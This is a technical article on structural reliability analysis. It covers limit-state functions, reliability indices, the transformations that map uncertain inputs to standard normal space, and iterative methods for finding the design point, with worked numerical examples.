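# Design-point importance sampling: from structural reliability engineering to learned systems

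## Stating the failure condition and the probability to be estimated

Structural reliability analysis computes how likely a structure is to fail when its loads, materials and dimensions are uncertain. The probabilities are small, often below one in ten thousand, and a computer model may take minutes or hours to check a single combination of loads and strengths. Design-point importance sampling is one way around this difficulty. It searches for the most probable combination of inputs that causes failure, called the design point, and then concentrates the model runs near it. Two related approximations, the first- and second-order reliability methods, use the same point but replace the boundary between safety and failure there with a simpler surface. The mathematics is not specific to structures, and engineers have since applied it to automated vehicles, controllers and neural-network classifiers.

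Structural reliability engineering grew out of a shortage of data. Full-scale structural failures are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting. To measure a probability of one in a million to within 10%, an engineer would have to watch about 100 million nominally identical structures. Builders long relied on a safety factor, the ratio of capacity to demand, which they set by judgment. Armen Der Kiureghian's textbook *Structural and System Reliability* traces the probabilistic alternative to Max Mayer in 1926 and then to Alfred Freudenthal, who argued for describing loads and capacities by probability distributions. Freudenthal's *Safety and the Probability of Structural Failure* (1956) derived safety factors from the expected variation of both, and Freudenthal, Garretts and Shinozuka (1966) tried such a method on a transmission tower and an aircraft wing. C. Allin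 Cornell laid the foundation for probabilistic design codes in 1969. Hasofer and Lind published a geometric measure of reliability in 1974, and from the late 1970s the groups around Rüdiger Rackwitz in Munich, Ove Ditlevsen in Denmark and Der Kiureghian at Berkeley developed the theory and the software. Importance sampling came to the field's attention through two 1983 papers, according to *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022).

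### The limit-state function

An analysis begins by defining failure. In *Structural Reliability Methods*, Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005) use the word for any behaviour the engineer defines as adverse. It may mean collapse in one study and excessive deflection in another, in either case within a stated period such as the design life. The engineer collects the uncertain quantities into a vector x and writes a limit-state function g(x) that is positive when the structure is safe and zero or negative when it fails. The inputs for which g equals zero form the limit-state surface, the boundary between the safe set and the failure set.

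Ditlevsen and Madsen start with a rope that carries a weight. If R is the strength of the rope (its resistance) and S is the load, the rope breaks when the load reaches the strength, so

g = R − S.

If the hook holding the rope can also fail, g becomes the smaller of the two strengths minus the load, and the limit-state surface has a corner. The surface can also be curved. Haukaas's *The Basic Reliability Problem* uses a limit u₀ on the displacement of a structure. For a cantilever of length L with a force F at its tip, this gives g = u₀ − FL³/(3EI), where E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. The displacement is proportional to the force, but g is still a nonlinear function of its inputs. For a whole building, g has no explicit formula. It is computed by a finite-element program, a numerical model that divides the structure into small pieces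 and returns one value of g for each set of inputs.

Many functions can describe the same failure. Ditlevsen and Madsen point out that g³ works as well as g because the two have the same sign everywhere, and ln(R/S) would work for the rope. The failure probability is the same for all of them, but an early reliability index depended on which function was chosen, a flaw that Hasofer and Lind fixed. Sign conventions also differ. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, count high values of g as failures, so anyone comparing formulas across papers has to check whether high or low values of g mean failure.

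### The failure probability

Besides g, the analyst needs a joint probability density f(x) for the inputs. The failure probability is the part of that density that lies over the failure set:

p_f = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx,

where I(x) is 1 if g(x) ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. For a rope whose strength and load are independent, the integral shrinks to one dimension. The load has density f_S(s) at the value s, and the strength lies at or below s with probability F_R(s), so p_f = ∫ F_R(s) f_S(s) ds. On a drawing of the two density curves it is tempting to read p_f off as the area where they overlap, and Haukaas warns that this is wrong.

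When R and S are both normal, no integration is necessary. Their difference is then normal as well, with mean μ_R − μ_S and variance σ_R² + σ_S², and

p_f = Φ(−β), with β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the strength has a mean of 40 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 3, and the load a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 4. Then β = 15/5 = 3 and p_f = 0.00135, or about one rope in 740.

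That figure depends on f as much as on g. A normal distribution allows negative strengths, which no rope has. This is harmless here because zero lies more than 13 standard deviations below the mean, but it matters for more variable materials. Ditlevsen and Madsen show that once the standard deviation of the strength reaches 1/β of its mean, no increase in the mean can bring the rope up to that β while that ratio holds. This limit is an artefact of the normal model. For the usual β of 4 or 5, they consider a normal distribution of strength hardly reasonable when the ratio exceeds about 0.15.

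### What it costs to count failures

With more inputs, or with g locked inside a program, the integral generally has no closed form. The plainest remedy is Monte Carlo simulation: draw N input vectors from f, run the model on each and divide the number of failures by N. This works for any g and any number of inputs, and on average it gives the right answer. The trouble is the scatter. Each run ends in failure with probability p, independently of the others, so the number of failures has variance Np(1 − p). The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by its mean, is therefore

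√((1 − p) / (Np)).

For small p, the relative standard error of a Monte Carlo estimate is very nearly one over the square root of the expected number of failures, so a 10% error requires about 100 failures. Collecting that many takes about 74,000 runs at p = 0.00135 and about 3.2 million at p = 0.0000317. If each run takes a minute, a single processor would finish the first job in seven weeks and the second in six years. *Overview of Structural Reliability Analysis Methods* (Huang, El Hami and Radi, 2016) gives the rule of thumb that a probability of 10⁻ᵐ takes about 10ᵐ⁺² runs.

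Neither the number of inputs nor the shape of g appears in the formula. Plain Monte Carlo is no worse with a thousand inputs than with two, so it is the natural check on any faster method when there is enough computing time to run it.

Importance sampling draws the inputs from a different density q(x), under which failures are common. The analyst can correct exactly for the change, because multiplying and dividing by q leaves the integral as it was:

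p_f = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

Importance sampling estimates the failure probability by drawing N samples from q, adding up the importance weights w(x) = f(x)/q(x) of the samples that fail, and dividing the sum by N. Where q is 90 times as dense as f, each failure adds 1/90 to the sum.

The identity holds for any density q that is positive wherever failures can occur, but a poorly chosen q can give an estimate with higher variance than plain Monte Carlo. When most of the failure probability lies in a small region where f is high, samples from elsewhere in the failure set add little to the sum. If q rarely samples that region, the estimate will usually be too low, and occasionally far too high when one sample there gets a huge weight.

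### The design point and the reliability index

To find where failures are most probable, engineers first transform the inputs into independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. They call the space of these variables standard normal space, or u-space. For the rope, R = 40 + 3u₁ and S = 25 + 4u₂, so u₁ and u₂ measure how many standard deviations R and S are from their means.

The strength, u₁, can be plotted on the horizontal axis, increasing to the right, and the load, u₂, on the vertical axis, increasing upwards. The origin represents an average rope under an average load. The probability density is highest there, and its contours are concentric circles around it. The limit-state surface is the straight line 15 + 3u₁ − 4u₂ = 0, which passes above and to the left of the origin. Every failure lies on the far side of this line. The smallest circle centred on the origin that reaches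 the line has radius 3 and touches it at u₁ = −1.8, u₂ = 2.4.

The point of contact is the design point u*, the failure point nearest the origin. It also has the highest density of any failure point, because the density falls off equally fast in every direction. Its distance from the origin is the reliability index β, and the unit vector from the origin towards it, here (−0.6, 0.8), is the direction vector α, so u* = βα. At the design point, strength and load are both 34.6 kN, which means a fairly weak rope is carrying a fairly heavy load. A rope of average strength would break only under a load at least 3.75 standard deviations above the mean, and an average load would break only a rope at least 5 standard deviations weaker than the mean. Both of those failures are further from the origin and so have lower density.

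The radius agrees with the β computed earlier from means and standard deviations because the line is straight. For a flat limit-state surface in any number of dimensions, p_f = Φ(−β) holds exactly, because only the position along α determines whether failure occurs, and that position is a standard normal variable. The table gives the conversion between β and p_f and the number of plain Monte Carlo runs needed for a 10% error.

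| β | p_f = Φ(−β) | About one in | Plain Monte Carlo runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 6 | 530 |
| 2 | 0.0228 | 44 | 4,300 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 740 | 74,000 |
| 4 | 0.0000317 | 32,000 | 3.2 million |
| 5 | 0.000000287 | 3.5 million | 350 million |

Haukaas cautions against taking the failure probability to be 10⁻ᵝ. At β = 3 the error is small, since 10⁻³ is close to the correct value of 0.00135, but at β = 5 it overstates the failure probability by a factor of about 35.

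When the limit-state surface is curved, p_f generally differs from Φ(−β), though sometimes only slightly. In an example with seven normal inputs, Huang and colleagues found β = 3.41, which gives a first-order estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. Their reference value from 10⁸ plain Monte Carlo runs was about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴.

A more serious reservation is that the design point may be less useful for sampling when there are many inputs. It is useful as long as its neighbourhood holds much of the failure probability, which Kinnear and DiazDelaO expect particularly when there are few inputs. In *Time-Variant Reliability Analysis by FORM and SORM*, Der Kiureghian (2024) explains that as the number of inputs increases, the volume further from the origin grows so quickly that the many less probable failures there can have a greater total probability than those near u*. He adds that the approximation still works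 in many structural problems with a large number of inputs because the limit-state surface is close to flat in most directions. This flatness is not guaranteed in other kinds of system.

### The order of an analysis

*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the analysis into four stages: defining the problem, selecting a method, implementing it and interpreting the result.

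1. Identify the uncertain inputs, give them a joint distribution and write g for the failure in question.
2. Choose a method to suit the number of inputs, the likely shape of the limit-state surface, the rarity of the failure and the cost of one model run.
3. Transform the inputs to u-space.
4. Search for the design point, which yields β and α.
5. Compute the first-order estimate (FORM) from the tangent plane at the design point, and if necessary the second-order estimate (SORM), which corrects for curvature.
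6. Sample around the design point to check or improve the estimate.
7. Work out which inputs drive the failure, and compare p_f with a target.

Step 2 is harder than it looks because, as Jeon and colleagues observe, the criteria for choosing a method can depend on numerical results that nobody has before the analysis. An analyst can therefore reasonably start with the first-order estimate, which takes little computation, and return to step 2 if the surface turns out to bend sharply or a second design point appears. Mistakes in steps 1 and 3 are more dangerous because, even with a wrong distribution parameter or an inconsistent transformation, the solver can still converge and return a plausible β for the wrong problem.

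## Measuring the distance to failure in standard normal space

For the rope, dividing the mean of R − S by its standard deviation gave the same β as measuring the distance to the limit-state surface, because R − S is linear. For a nonlinear g, the two methods can give different results, and the ratio of mean to standard deviation can even give different values of β for the same structure.

### Cornell's index

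The first calculation goes back to *A Probability-Based Structural Code* (Cornell, 1969). Cornell wanted a design code that required only means and measures of scatter, so that engineers would not have to settle on full probability distributions. His index is the mean of g divided by its standard deviation, which gives the number of standard deviations between the mean and zero.

When g is nonlinear, its mean and standard deviation depend on the full distribution of the inputs, which is what the method was supposed to avoid. Engineers therefore replaced g by its tangent at the input means μ. With ∇g for the vector of partial derivatives of g at μ, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the inputs, the index becomes

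β_C = g(μ) / √(∇gᵀ Σ ∇g).

Haukaas's *Invariance Problem* (2024) gives an example of what goes wrong. The strength R has mean 30 and standard deviation 5, the load S has mean 20 and standard deviation 10, and their correlation is 0.5. Failure occurs when the load reaches the strength, so an engineer can write g as R − S, ln(R/S) or 1 − S/R.

Take the logarithm. At the means, g = ln(30/20) = 0.405. The partial derivatives there are 1/30 for R and −1/20 for S, and the covariance of R and S is 0.5 × 5 × 10 = 25. The variance of the tangent is then

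(1/30)² × 25 + (1/20)² × 100 − 2 × (1/30)(1/20) × 25 = 0.0278 + 0.2500 − 0.0833 = 0.1944.

Its square root is 0.441, so β_C = 0.405/0.441 = 0.920. The same steps for the other two forms give noticeably higher values.

| Form of g | Value at the means | Standard deviation of the tangent | Cornell's index | Φ(−β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R − S | 10 | 8.66 | 1.155 | 0.124 |
| ln(R/S) | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.920 | 0.179 |
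| 1 − S/R | 0.333 | 0.294 | 1.134 | 0.128 |

The error arises because the tangent matches g at the means, well inside the safe set, but the engineer uses it to locate a boundary some distance away. When R is 30, failure begins at S = 30, but the tangent to the logarithm reaches zero at S = 28.1. The tangent to 1 − S/R does reach zero at 30, but its slope is wrong. The critical load it gives rises by only two units for every three units of strength, when it should rise one for one.

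The discrepancy can be much larger. In Song's *Topics in Structural Reliability*, the function X₁² + 3X₂ gives an index of 1.81, and the same function divided by X₁² gives 2.62. Converting these to probabilities with Φ(−β) gives 0.035 and 0.0044, which differ by a factor of eight even though the failure condition is the same. Ditlevsen and Madsen replace g by g³, which cubes the numerator and multiplies every derivative by 3g(μ)², so the index drops to exactly a third. Better data on the inputs would not remove this factor of three, because it does not depend on their standard deviations.

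Engineers used the index anyway, and Ditlevsen and Madsen explain why this did little harm at first. The early applications mostly compared similar designs using the same formula for g, for instance when a committee calibrated a code rule so that β varied little across the structures it covered. The flaw matters when someone compares different kinds of structures, such as a beam and a dam.

### Hasofer and Lind's distance

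*Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (Hasofer and Lind, 1974) kept the means and covariances but defined the index as the distance to the limit-state surface. Rewriting g in an equivalent form does not change where g equals zero, so the distance stays the same.

The distance needs coordinates in which the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. A linear map x = μ + Ty provides them if the matrix T satisfies TTᵀ = Σ. The usual choice for T is the Cholesky factor of Σ, a triangular matrix that serves as its square root. For Haukaas's strength and load it gives

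R = 30 + 5y₁
S = 20 + 5y₁ + 8.66y₂.

The shared term 5y₁ produces the correlation. On the limit-state surface R equals S, so the terms in y₁ cancel, leaving 8.66y₂ = 10, or y₂ = 1.155. The surface is a horizontal line, and its nearest point to the origin is (0, 1.155), where strength and load are both 30. Since ln(R/S) and 1 − S/R are zero on the same line, all three forms now give β = 1.155. Cornell's index already had this value for R − S because that function is linear, so linearizing it introduces no error.

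Other matrices T also satisfy the condition, but switching between them only rotates or reflects the standard normal space about the origin. Ditlevsen and Madsen write the distance without T, as the smallest value of √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) on the surface. At R = S = 30 the expression under the root is 4/3, which again gives a distance of 1.155. By convention, β is negative if the average structure fails.

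Finding the nearest point on a curved surface takes a numerical search. The distance β to that point does not determine the failure probability by itself, partly because the probability also depends on the surface's shape. If there are two independent standard normal inputs and every point outside the circle of radius 3 is a failure, p_f is e^(−4.5) = 0.0111, about eight times the value for a straight surface at the same distance.

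The other reason is that means and covariances only partly describe a distribution. Suppose a structure fails when a load with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4. Hasofer and Lind's index is 3 whatever the load's distribution. A normal load exceeds 4 with probability 0.00135, but an exponential load with the same mean and standard deviation does so with probability e⁻⁴ = 0.0183, nearly 14 times as often.

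### Inputs that are not normal

An analyst who knows the distributions can take account of them by changing the map. For a single input with distribution function F, the rule is to match percentiles:

u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)).

A load of 4 lies at the 98.17th percentile of the exponential distribution above. A standard normal variable reaches that percentile at 2.09, so β is now 2.09, and Φ(−2.09) gives the correct 0.0183. When the inputs are independent, it is enough to apply this rule to each one. The engineering model stays in physical units, so the analyst converts each trial point u back to x before evaluating g(x).

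Matching percentiles preserves probability exactly, but it bends the limit-state surface. In an example from *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, a failure condition that is linear in two correlated non-normal inputs becomes strongly nonlinear in u-space. A simple formula for g therefore doesn't guarantee a flat surface in u-space.

### The Rosenblatt transformation

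Dependent inputs need another step, because transforming each one separately leaves them dependent. The general solution is a transformation that the statistician Murray Rosenblatt published in 1952. Hohenbichler and Rackwitz (1981), in *Non-Normal Dependent Vectors in Structural Safety*, developed a transformation of this kind for reliability analysis. It takes the inputs in sequence:

1. Convert x₁ with its own distribution: u₁ = Φ⁻¹(F₁(x₁)).
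2. Convert x₂ with its conditional distribution given x₁: u₂ = Φ⁻¹(F₂|₁(x₂ | x₁)).
3. Continue in the same way, conditioning each input on all those before it.

The results are independent because u₂ depends only on where x₂ ranks among the values it could take given x₁, and knowing u₁ gives no information about that rank.

Suppose Haukaas's strength R and load S are jointly normal. Transforming strength first gives u₁ = (R − 30)/5. Given R, the load is normal with mean 20 + (R − 30) and standard deviation 8.66, so u₂ = (S − 20 − (R − 30))/8.66. Solving these two equations for R and S gives the Cholesky map again, so β is still 1.155.

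The analyst could equally start with the load. Then u₁ = (S − 20)/10, and given S the strength has mean 30 + 0.25(S − 20) and standard deviation 4.33. The limit-state surface is now a sloping line whose nearest point is (1.00, −0.58), again at distance 1.155 with strength and load both at 30. But the direction vector changes from (0, 1) to (0.87, −0.50). The squared component for u₁ is zero when strength comes first and three quarters when load comes first, so with dependent inputs the squared components do not simply measure the importance of strength and load.

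The order can affect β too. Lebrun and Dutfoy (2009) show this in *Do Rosenblatt and Nataf isoprobabilistic transformations really differ?* with two exponential inputs, X₁ with mean 1 and X₂ with mean 1/3. Failure occurs when 8X₁ + 2X₂ is 1 or less. They link the inputs with a Frank copula. A copula describes how the percentiles of several inputs vary together, separately from the distribution of each input. In this one, low values of X₁ tend to accompany low values of X₂.

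The point x₁ = x₂ = 0.1 lies on the limit-state surface. If we transform X₁ first, x₁ is at the 9.5th percentile and x₂ is at the 82.7th percentile of its distribution given x₁. The point then maps to (−1.31, 0.94) in u-space, 1.61 from the origin. If we transform X₂ first, x₂ is at the 25.9th percentile and x₁ is at the 10.6th percentile given x₂. The same point then maps to (−0.65, −1.25), 1.40 from the origin.

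| | X₁ first | X₂ first |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the point (0.1, 0.1) | 1.61 | 1.40 |
| β | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| First-order estimate | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Exact p_f | 0.1038 | 0.1038 |

Both orders preserve probability exactly, so the failure set has probability 0.1038 under each. The shape of its boundary depends on the order, however, and a tangent plane fits one shape better than the other. The first-order estimate is therefore about 3% too high under one order and about 18% too high under the other.

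With n inputs there are n! possible orders, or 3.6 million for ten inputs, but trying two or three takes little computation. If their first-order estimates disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the estimates can share the same error. When Lebrun and Dutfoy gave the same two inputs the dependence of a normal distribution, both orders produced β = 1.30 and an estimate of 0.0976, about 12% above the exact value of 0.0873. They prove that for this kind of dependence, changing the order only rotates or reflects u-space.

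The conditional distributions are the main obstacle in practice. Many engineers lack the data to estimate them, and *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) notes that computing all of them is often difficult.

### The Nataf transformation

What engineers more often have is a distribution for each input, called its marginal distribution, and a table of correlations. Der Kiureghian and Liu (1986), in *Structural Reliability under Incomplete Probability Information*, set out to make reliability analysis possible with partial information of this kind. The approach associated with their work uses a model that A. Nataf had published in 1962, and it has three steps:

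1. Match percentiles for each input separately: zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(xᵢ)).
2. Treat the zᵢ as jointly normal, with an adjusted correlation matrix.
3. Remove the correlation by multiplying z by the inverse of the Cholesky factor of that matrix.

For two inputs the last step gives u₁ = z₁ and u₂ = (z₂ − ρ′z₁)/√(1 − ρ′²), where ρ′ is the adjusted correlation.

The adjustment is necessary because matching percentiles stretches some parts of a distribution more than others, and this changes the correlation. The analyst looks for the ρ′ that reproduces the known correlation ρ between the original inputs:

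ρ = ∬ [(x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁] [(x₂ − μ₂)/σ₂] φ₂(z₁, z₂; ρ′) dz₁ dz₂.

Here φ₂ is the density of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ′, and each xᵢ is the value at the same percentile as zᵢ. Each pair of inputs has its own equation, which usually has to be solved numerically.

Lognormal inputs are an exception. If V₁ and V₂ are their standard deviations divided by their means, then

ρ′ = ln(1 + ρV₁V₂) / √(ln(1 + V₁²) ln(1 + V₂²)).

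If Haukaas's strength R and load S are instead lognormal, with the same means, standard deviations and correlation as before, their coefficients of variation V are 1/6 and 1/2. The correlation between their logarithms is then 0.522, slightly higher than the 0.5 between R and S. The limit-state surface ln R = ln S is linear in z₁ and z₂, so it is flat, and β = 1.225 gives the exact failure probability for this model, 0.110, compared with 0.124 for normal inputs.

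Some combinations of marginals and correlation are impossible. For two lognormal inputs whose standard deviations equal their means, a correlation of −0.5 already requires ρ′ = −1. An analyst who enters −0.6 will find no solution because no joint distribution with those marginals has that correlation, so the remedy is to re-examine the data.

### The Gaussian copula and joint extremes

Marginals and correlations do not determine a joint distribution, so the Nataf model needs a further assumption. For years its users presented it as a way to compute with incomplete information. Lebrun and Dutfoy showed in an earlier paper that step 2 amounts to assuming that the inputs have a Gaussian copula, the copula of a multivariate normal distribution. In their 2009 paper, they showed that under this assumption the Nataf and Rosenblatt transformations are identical, provided both take the inputs in the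 same order. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on whether a Gaussian copula suits the inputs.

A Gaussian copula is a poor choice for inputs that reach extreme values together. Two inputs are tail dependent if the probability that one exceeds a high percentile, given that the other does, does not fall to zero as the percentile approaches 100. Torre, Marelli and colleagues (2017), in *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies*, point out that under a Gaussian copula this probability does fall to zero, so the model assigns negligible probability to joint extremes. This holds even for strongly correlated inputs, as long as the correlation is below 1.

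The difference is large at the levels that matter for structural safety. Kendall's tau, a rank-based measure of dependence, is the probability that two random observations rank the same way on both inputs, minus the probability that they rank in opposite ways. A Gaussian copula with ρ′ = 0.5 and a Gumbel copula with parameter 1.5 both have a tau of one third, but the Gumbel copula has tail dependence for high values. When one load exceeds its 99.9th percentile, the probability that the other does too is about 5% under the Gaussian copula and 41% under the Gumbel. Both loads exceed that level about once in 18,000 draws under the Gaussian copula and once in 2,400 under the Gumbel.

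If failure requires two high loads at once, an analyst who wrongly assumes a Gaussian copula can get a p_f several times too low. Torre and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption on finite-element models of two trusses whose inputs had non-Gaussian dependence. The assumption gave wrong failure probabilities, and changing the estimation method could not correct them. They got much more accurate estimates with vine copulas, which model the dependence among many inputs by combining copulas for pairs of inputs.

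### Choosing a transformation

If the inputs are independent, the analyst only has to match percentiles, and the two transformations coincide. If physical reasoning or measurements provide conditional distributions, such as the distribution of wave height for a given wind speed, the Rosenblatt transformation can use them directly, in the order given.

With enough joint observations, the analyst can fit the dependence between the inputs instead of assuming it. A vine copula suits this because algorithms exist to compute the conditional distributions used in the Rosenblatt transformation. The number of possible vines grows extremely fast with the number of inputs, so Torre and colleagues arrange the vine to capture the most strongly dependent pairs first instead of trying every vine. The fit will be least certain in the tails, where even a large data set may contain few joint extremes.

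Ko and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Quadratic Point Estimate Method for Uncertainty Quantification with Dependent Non-Gaussian Inputs*, distinguish this situation from one where only marginals and correlations are available. The Nataf transformation is the practical starting point there, but its result deserves some suspicion. Lebrun writes in the lecture slides *Introduction aux copules* (2010) that treating dependence through linear correlations alone is generally a very bad idea. A sensible test is to repeat the analysis with a tail-dependent copula that has the same correlations. If p_f changes by a factor of five, the analyst needs to learn more about the dependence before refining anything else.

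When there are some observations but too few to fit a vine copula, it helps to estimate Kendall's tau for each pair of variables. Matching percentiles does not change tau, and for a Gaussian copula ρ′ = sin(πτ/2), so the analyst can compute ρ′ without solving the integral equation.

The program described in *Open TURNS* (2015) selects the transformation automatically. It uses the Nataf transformation for a Gaussian copula, a generalised version for other elliptical copulas such as Student's t, and the Rosenblatt transformation for everything else. The generalised version maps the variables to a space that is symmetric about the origin but not normal, so Φ(−β) no longer gives the probability beyond a flat surface. The analyst still has to specify the right copula.

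When the input distribution is available only through samples, a normalizing flow can map the inputs to standard normal space. The flow is an invertible neural network trained on those samples. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues demonstrated this for simulated vehicles in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025).

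## Finding the design point

When the limit-state surface is curved, finding the design point means solving an optimisation problem:

minimise |u| subject to g(u) = 0.

The design point lies on the surface, and the line to it from the origin meets the surface at a right angle, since otherwise a small move along the surface would bring the point closer to the origin. The gradient ∇g is also perpendicular to the surface and points towards the safe side. If the structure is safe on average, the origin is on the safe side, so u and ∇g point in opposite directions at the design point.

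### The HL-RF step

The usual search is an iteration that Hasofer and Lind proposed in 1974 and that Rackwitz and Fiessler extended to non-normal inputs in 1978. Engineers call it HL-RF. At the current point u_k it replaces g by its tangent,

g(u) ≈ g(u_k) + ∇g·(u − u_k),

and moves to the point nearest the origin where this tangent is zero. The zeros of the tangent form a plane perpendicular to ∇g, so the nearest point is t∇g for some number t. Substituting t∇g for u gives g(u_k) + t|∇g|² − ∇g·u_k = 0, and therefore

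u_{k+1} = [(∇g·u_k − g(u_k)) / |∇g|²] ∇g.

Each step projects the origin onto the linearised surface. (DeepFool, an attack on neural-network classifiers, uses a similar linearisation.)

Suppose the strength of the rope varies only because its diameter does. Strength is proportional to the cross-section, and so to the square of the diameter. If the diameter has a standard deviation of 5% and a rope of average diameter holds 40 kN, then R = 40(1 + 0.05u₁)². With the load S = 25 + 4u₂ as before,

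g = 15 + 4u₁ + 0.1u₁² − 4u₂ and ∇g = (4 + 0.2u₁, −4).

At the origin g is 15 and the gradient is (4, −4), so the first step goes to −(15/32) × (4, −4) = (−1.875, 1.875). There g is 0.352 and the gradient is (3.625, −4). The multiplier becomes (−14.297 − 0.352)/29.141 = −0.5027, and the second step goes to (−1.822, 2.011).

| Step | u₁ | u₂ | g | Distance from origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
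| 1 | −1.875 | 1.875 | 0.352 | 2.652 |
| 2 | −1.822 | 2.011 | 0.0003 | 2.714 |
| 3 | −1.825 | 2.008 | below 0.000001 | 2.714 |

Three steps give β = 2.714. The most probable failure is a rope 9% thinner than average under a load of 33 kN.

### Cycling and chaos

With a single input, the formula reduces to u − g/g′, which is Newton's method for finding a zero. Newton's method can cycle without converging. For example, g = u³ − 2u + 2 has its only zero, and therefore its design point, at u = −1.77. At u = 0, g is 2 and the slope is −2, so the search moves to u = 1. There, g and the slope are both 1, so the search returns to 0 and repeats the cycle forever. A search that starts at −1 reaches −1.769 in six steps.

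With more inputs, curvature can cause cycling even close to the design point. Suppose the surface near it is u₂ = β + ½κu₁², which bends away from the origin with curvature κ. With g = β + ½κu₁² − u₂, one step of the HL-RF formula turns a small sideways error u₁ into roughly −βκu₁. For the rope, βκ is 0.055, so each step reverses the error and shrinks it to about 6% of its previous size. If βκ is greater than 1, the error grows.

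With β = 3 and κ = 0.5, a search that starts slightly off the axis ends up alternating between (1.155, 2) and (−1.155, 2). Both points are 2.31 from the origin, and g is 1.33 at both, so neither is near failure. A program that stops when β no longer changes would still report 2.31 instead of 3, which would make the first-order failure probability nearly eight times too high.

Some published procedures have stopping rules with this weakness. *An Enhanced HL-RF Method for the Computation of Structural Failure Probability* (Keshtegar and Miri, 2013) lists the steps of HL-RF with a stopping test on β alone. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a short HL-RF program written by ChatGPT, which stops as soon as either β or u settles and never tests g. The program worked on the paper's two-input problem, converging in six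 iterations to a failure probability of 0.00307, compared with 0.00287 from ten million Monte Carlo runs.

Keshtegar and Miri also documented cases where HL-RF cycles. For g = x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ − 20, where both inputs have mean 10 and standard deviation 5, it alternated between two points. The failure set is a small closed region with a sharply bent boundary, and βκ is about 15 at its design point. On a pipeline problem with four inputs, HL-RF alternated between β = 1.05 and β = 1.15, although the correct value is 1.33.

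The HL-RF iterates may never repeat. Yang (2010), in *Chaos control for numerical instability of first order reliability method*, treated HL-RF as a dynamical system and found chaos as well as periodic oscillation. Meng, Li and colleagues, in *A new directional stability transformation method of chaos control*, derived the Lyapunov exponents of HL-RF, which measure how fast iterates from two almost identical starting points move apart. A positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos.

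### Shorter steps and merit functions

The simplest fix is to move only a fraction λ of the way to the HL-RF point. Each iteration then multiplies the sideways error by 1 − λ(1 + βκ), so the search is stable near the design point if λ is less than 2/(1 + βκ). In the example with β = 3 and κ = 0.5, it is stable for any λ below 0.8. For Keshtegar and Miri's function the limit is about 0.12, and a step that short closes only 12% of the remaining gap to the surface. Their method adjusts λ at every iteration and took 67 iterations on this function. On the pipeline problem it took 33, compared with 285 for Yang's chaos control.

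A merit function lets the program choose the step length by a test. Zhang and Der Kiureghian, in *Two Improved Algorithms for Reliability Analysis*, use

m(u) = ½|u|² + c|g(u)|,

which penalises distance from the origin and distance from the surface together. They prove that the HL-RF direction always leads downhill on m, except at a solution, provided that c is greater than |u|/|∇g|. The program tries a full step, and if m does not fall by a set fraction of what its slope predicts, it tries a shorter one, typically half as long. This is the Armijo rule. In the two-point cycle above, a full step leaves m unchanged, so the program halves it and lands on (0, 2). The next full step reaches the design point (0, 3).

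Testing a step requires only g, not its gradient. An earlier merit function by Liu and Der Kiureghian included the gradient, so each test took more computation. Zhang and Der Kiureghian compared the two on the pipeline problem and on an elastic plate with 20 random stiffness values. The last column below gives the total number of runs if each gradient takes one extra run per input.

| Problem | Merit function | Steps | Runs of g | Gradients | Total runs with finite differences |
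|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, 4 inputs | Earlier | 8 | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| Pipeline, 4 inputs | Improved | 6 | 17 | 7 | 45 |
| Plate, 20 inputs | Earlier | 16 | 21 | 21 | 441 |
| Plate, 20 inputs | Improved | 3 | 8 | 4 | 88 |

Zhang and Der Kiureghian describe their method as globally convergent for differentiable g, but some searches still fail. On the cubic, the line search stops the iterates from jumping between 0 and 1, but they can then get stuck near u = 0.82, where g has a local minimum of 0.91. Because the slope there is zero, no finite c satisfies the condition.

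### General optimisers and searches without gradients

Sequential quadratic programming is a general method for constrained optimisation. Like HL-RF, it linearises the constraint at every step, but it also estimates the curvature from successive gradients, so it is less likely to oscillate on a curved surface. It requires a larger program and a matrix of curvature estimates, which has about 20,000 distinct entries for 200 inputs. Barbato, Gu and Conte (2010), in *New Multidimensional Visualization Technique for Limit-State Surfaces in Nonlinear Finite-Element Reliability Analysis*, used a program of this kind, SNOPT, on finite-element models. They estimated that a first-order analysis usually takes 10 to 100 evaluations of g, almost regardless of how small the failure probability is.

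Other searches don't use the gradient. The reliability software of CEA, the French atomic energy commission, can use COBYLA, an optimiser that fits linear models to values of g at nearby points. For n inputs, COBYLA must evaluate g at least n + 1 times before its first step. *Hybrid FORM-Sampling simulation method for finding design point and importance vector* (Malakzadeh and Daei, 2020) searches for the design point by importance sampling and adjusts the spread of the samples during the search.

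Genetic algorithms search more widely than gradient methods. das Neves Carneiro and Conceição António (2023), in *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem*, treat direction and distance as separate variables. Their algorithm keeps a population of directions, moves outwards along each one until g reaches zero, and favours the directions with the shortest distances. This helps on problems where gradient methods often diverge, which they say include those with many inputs, strongly concave functions or non-smooth responses.

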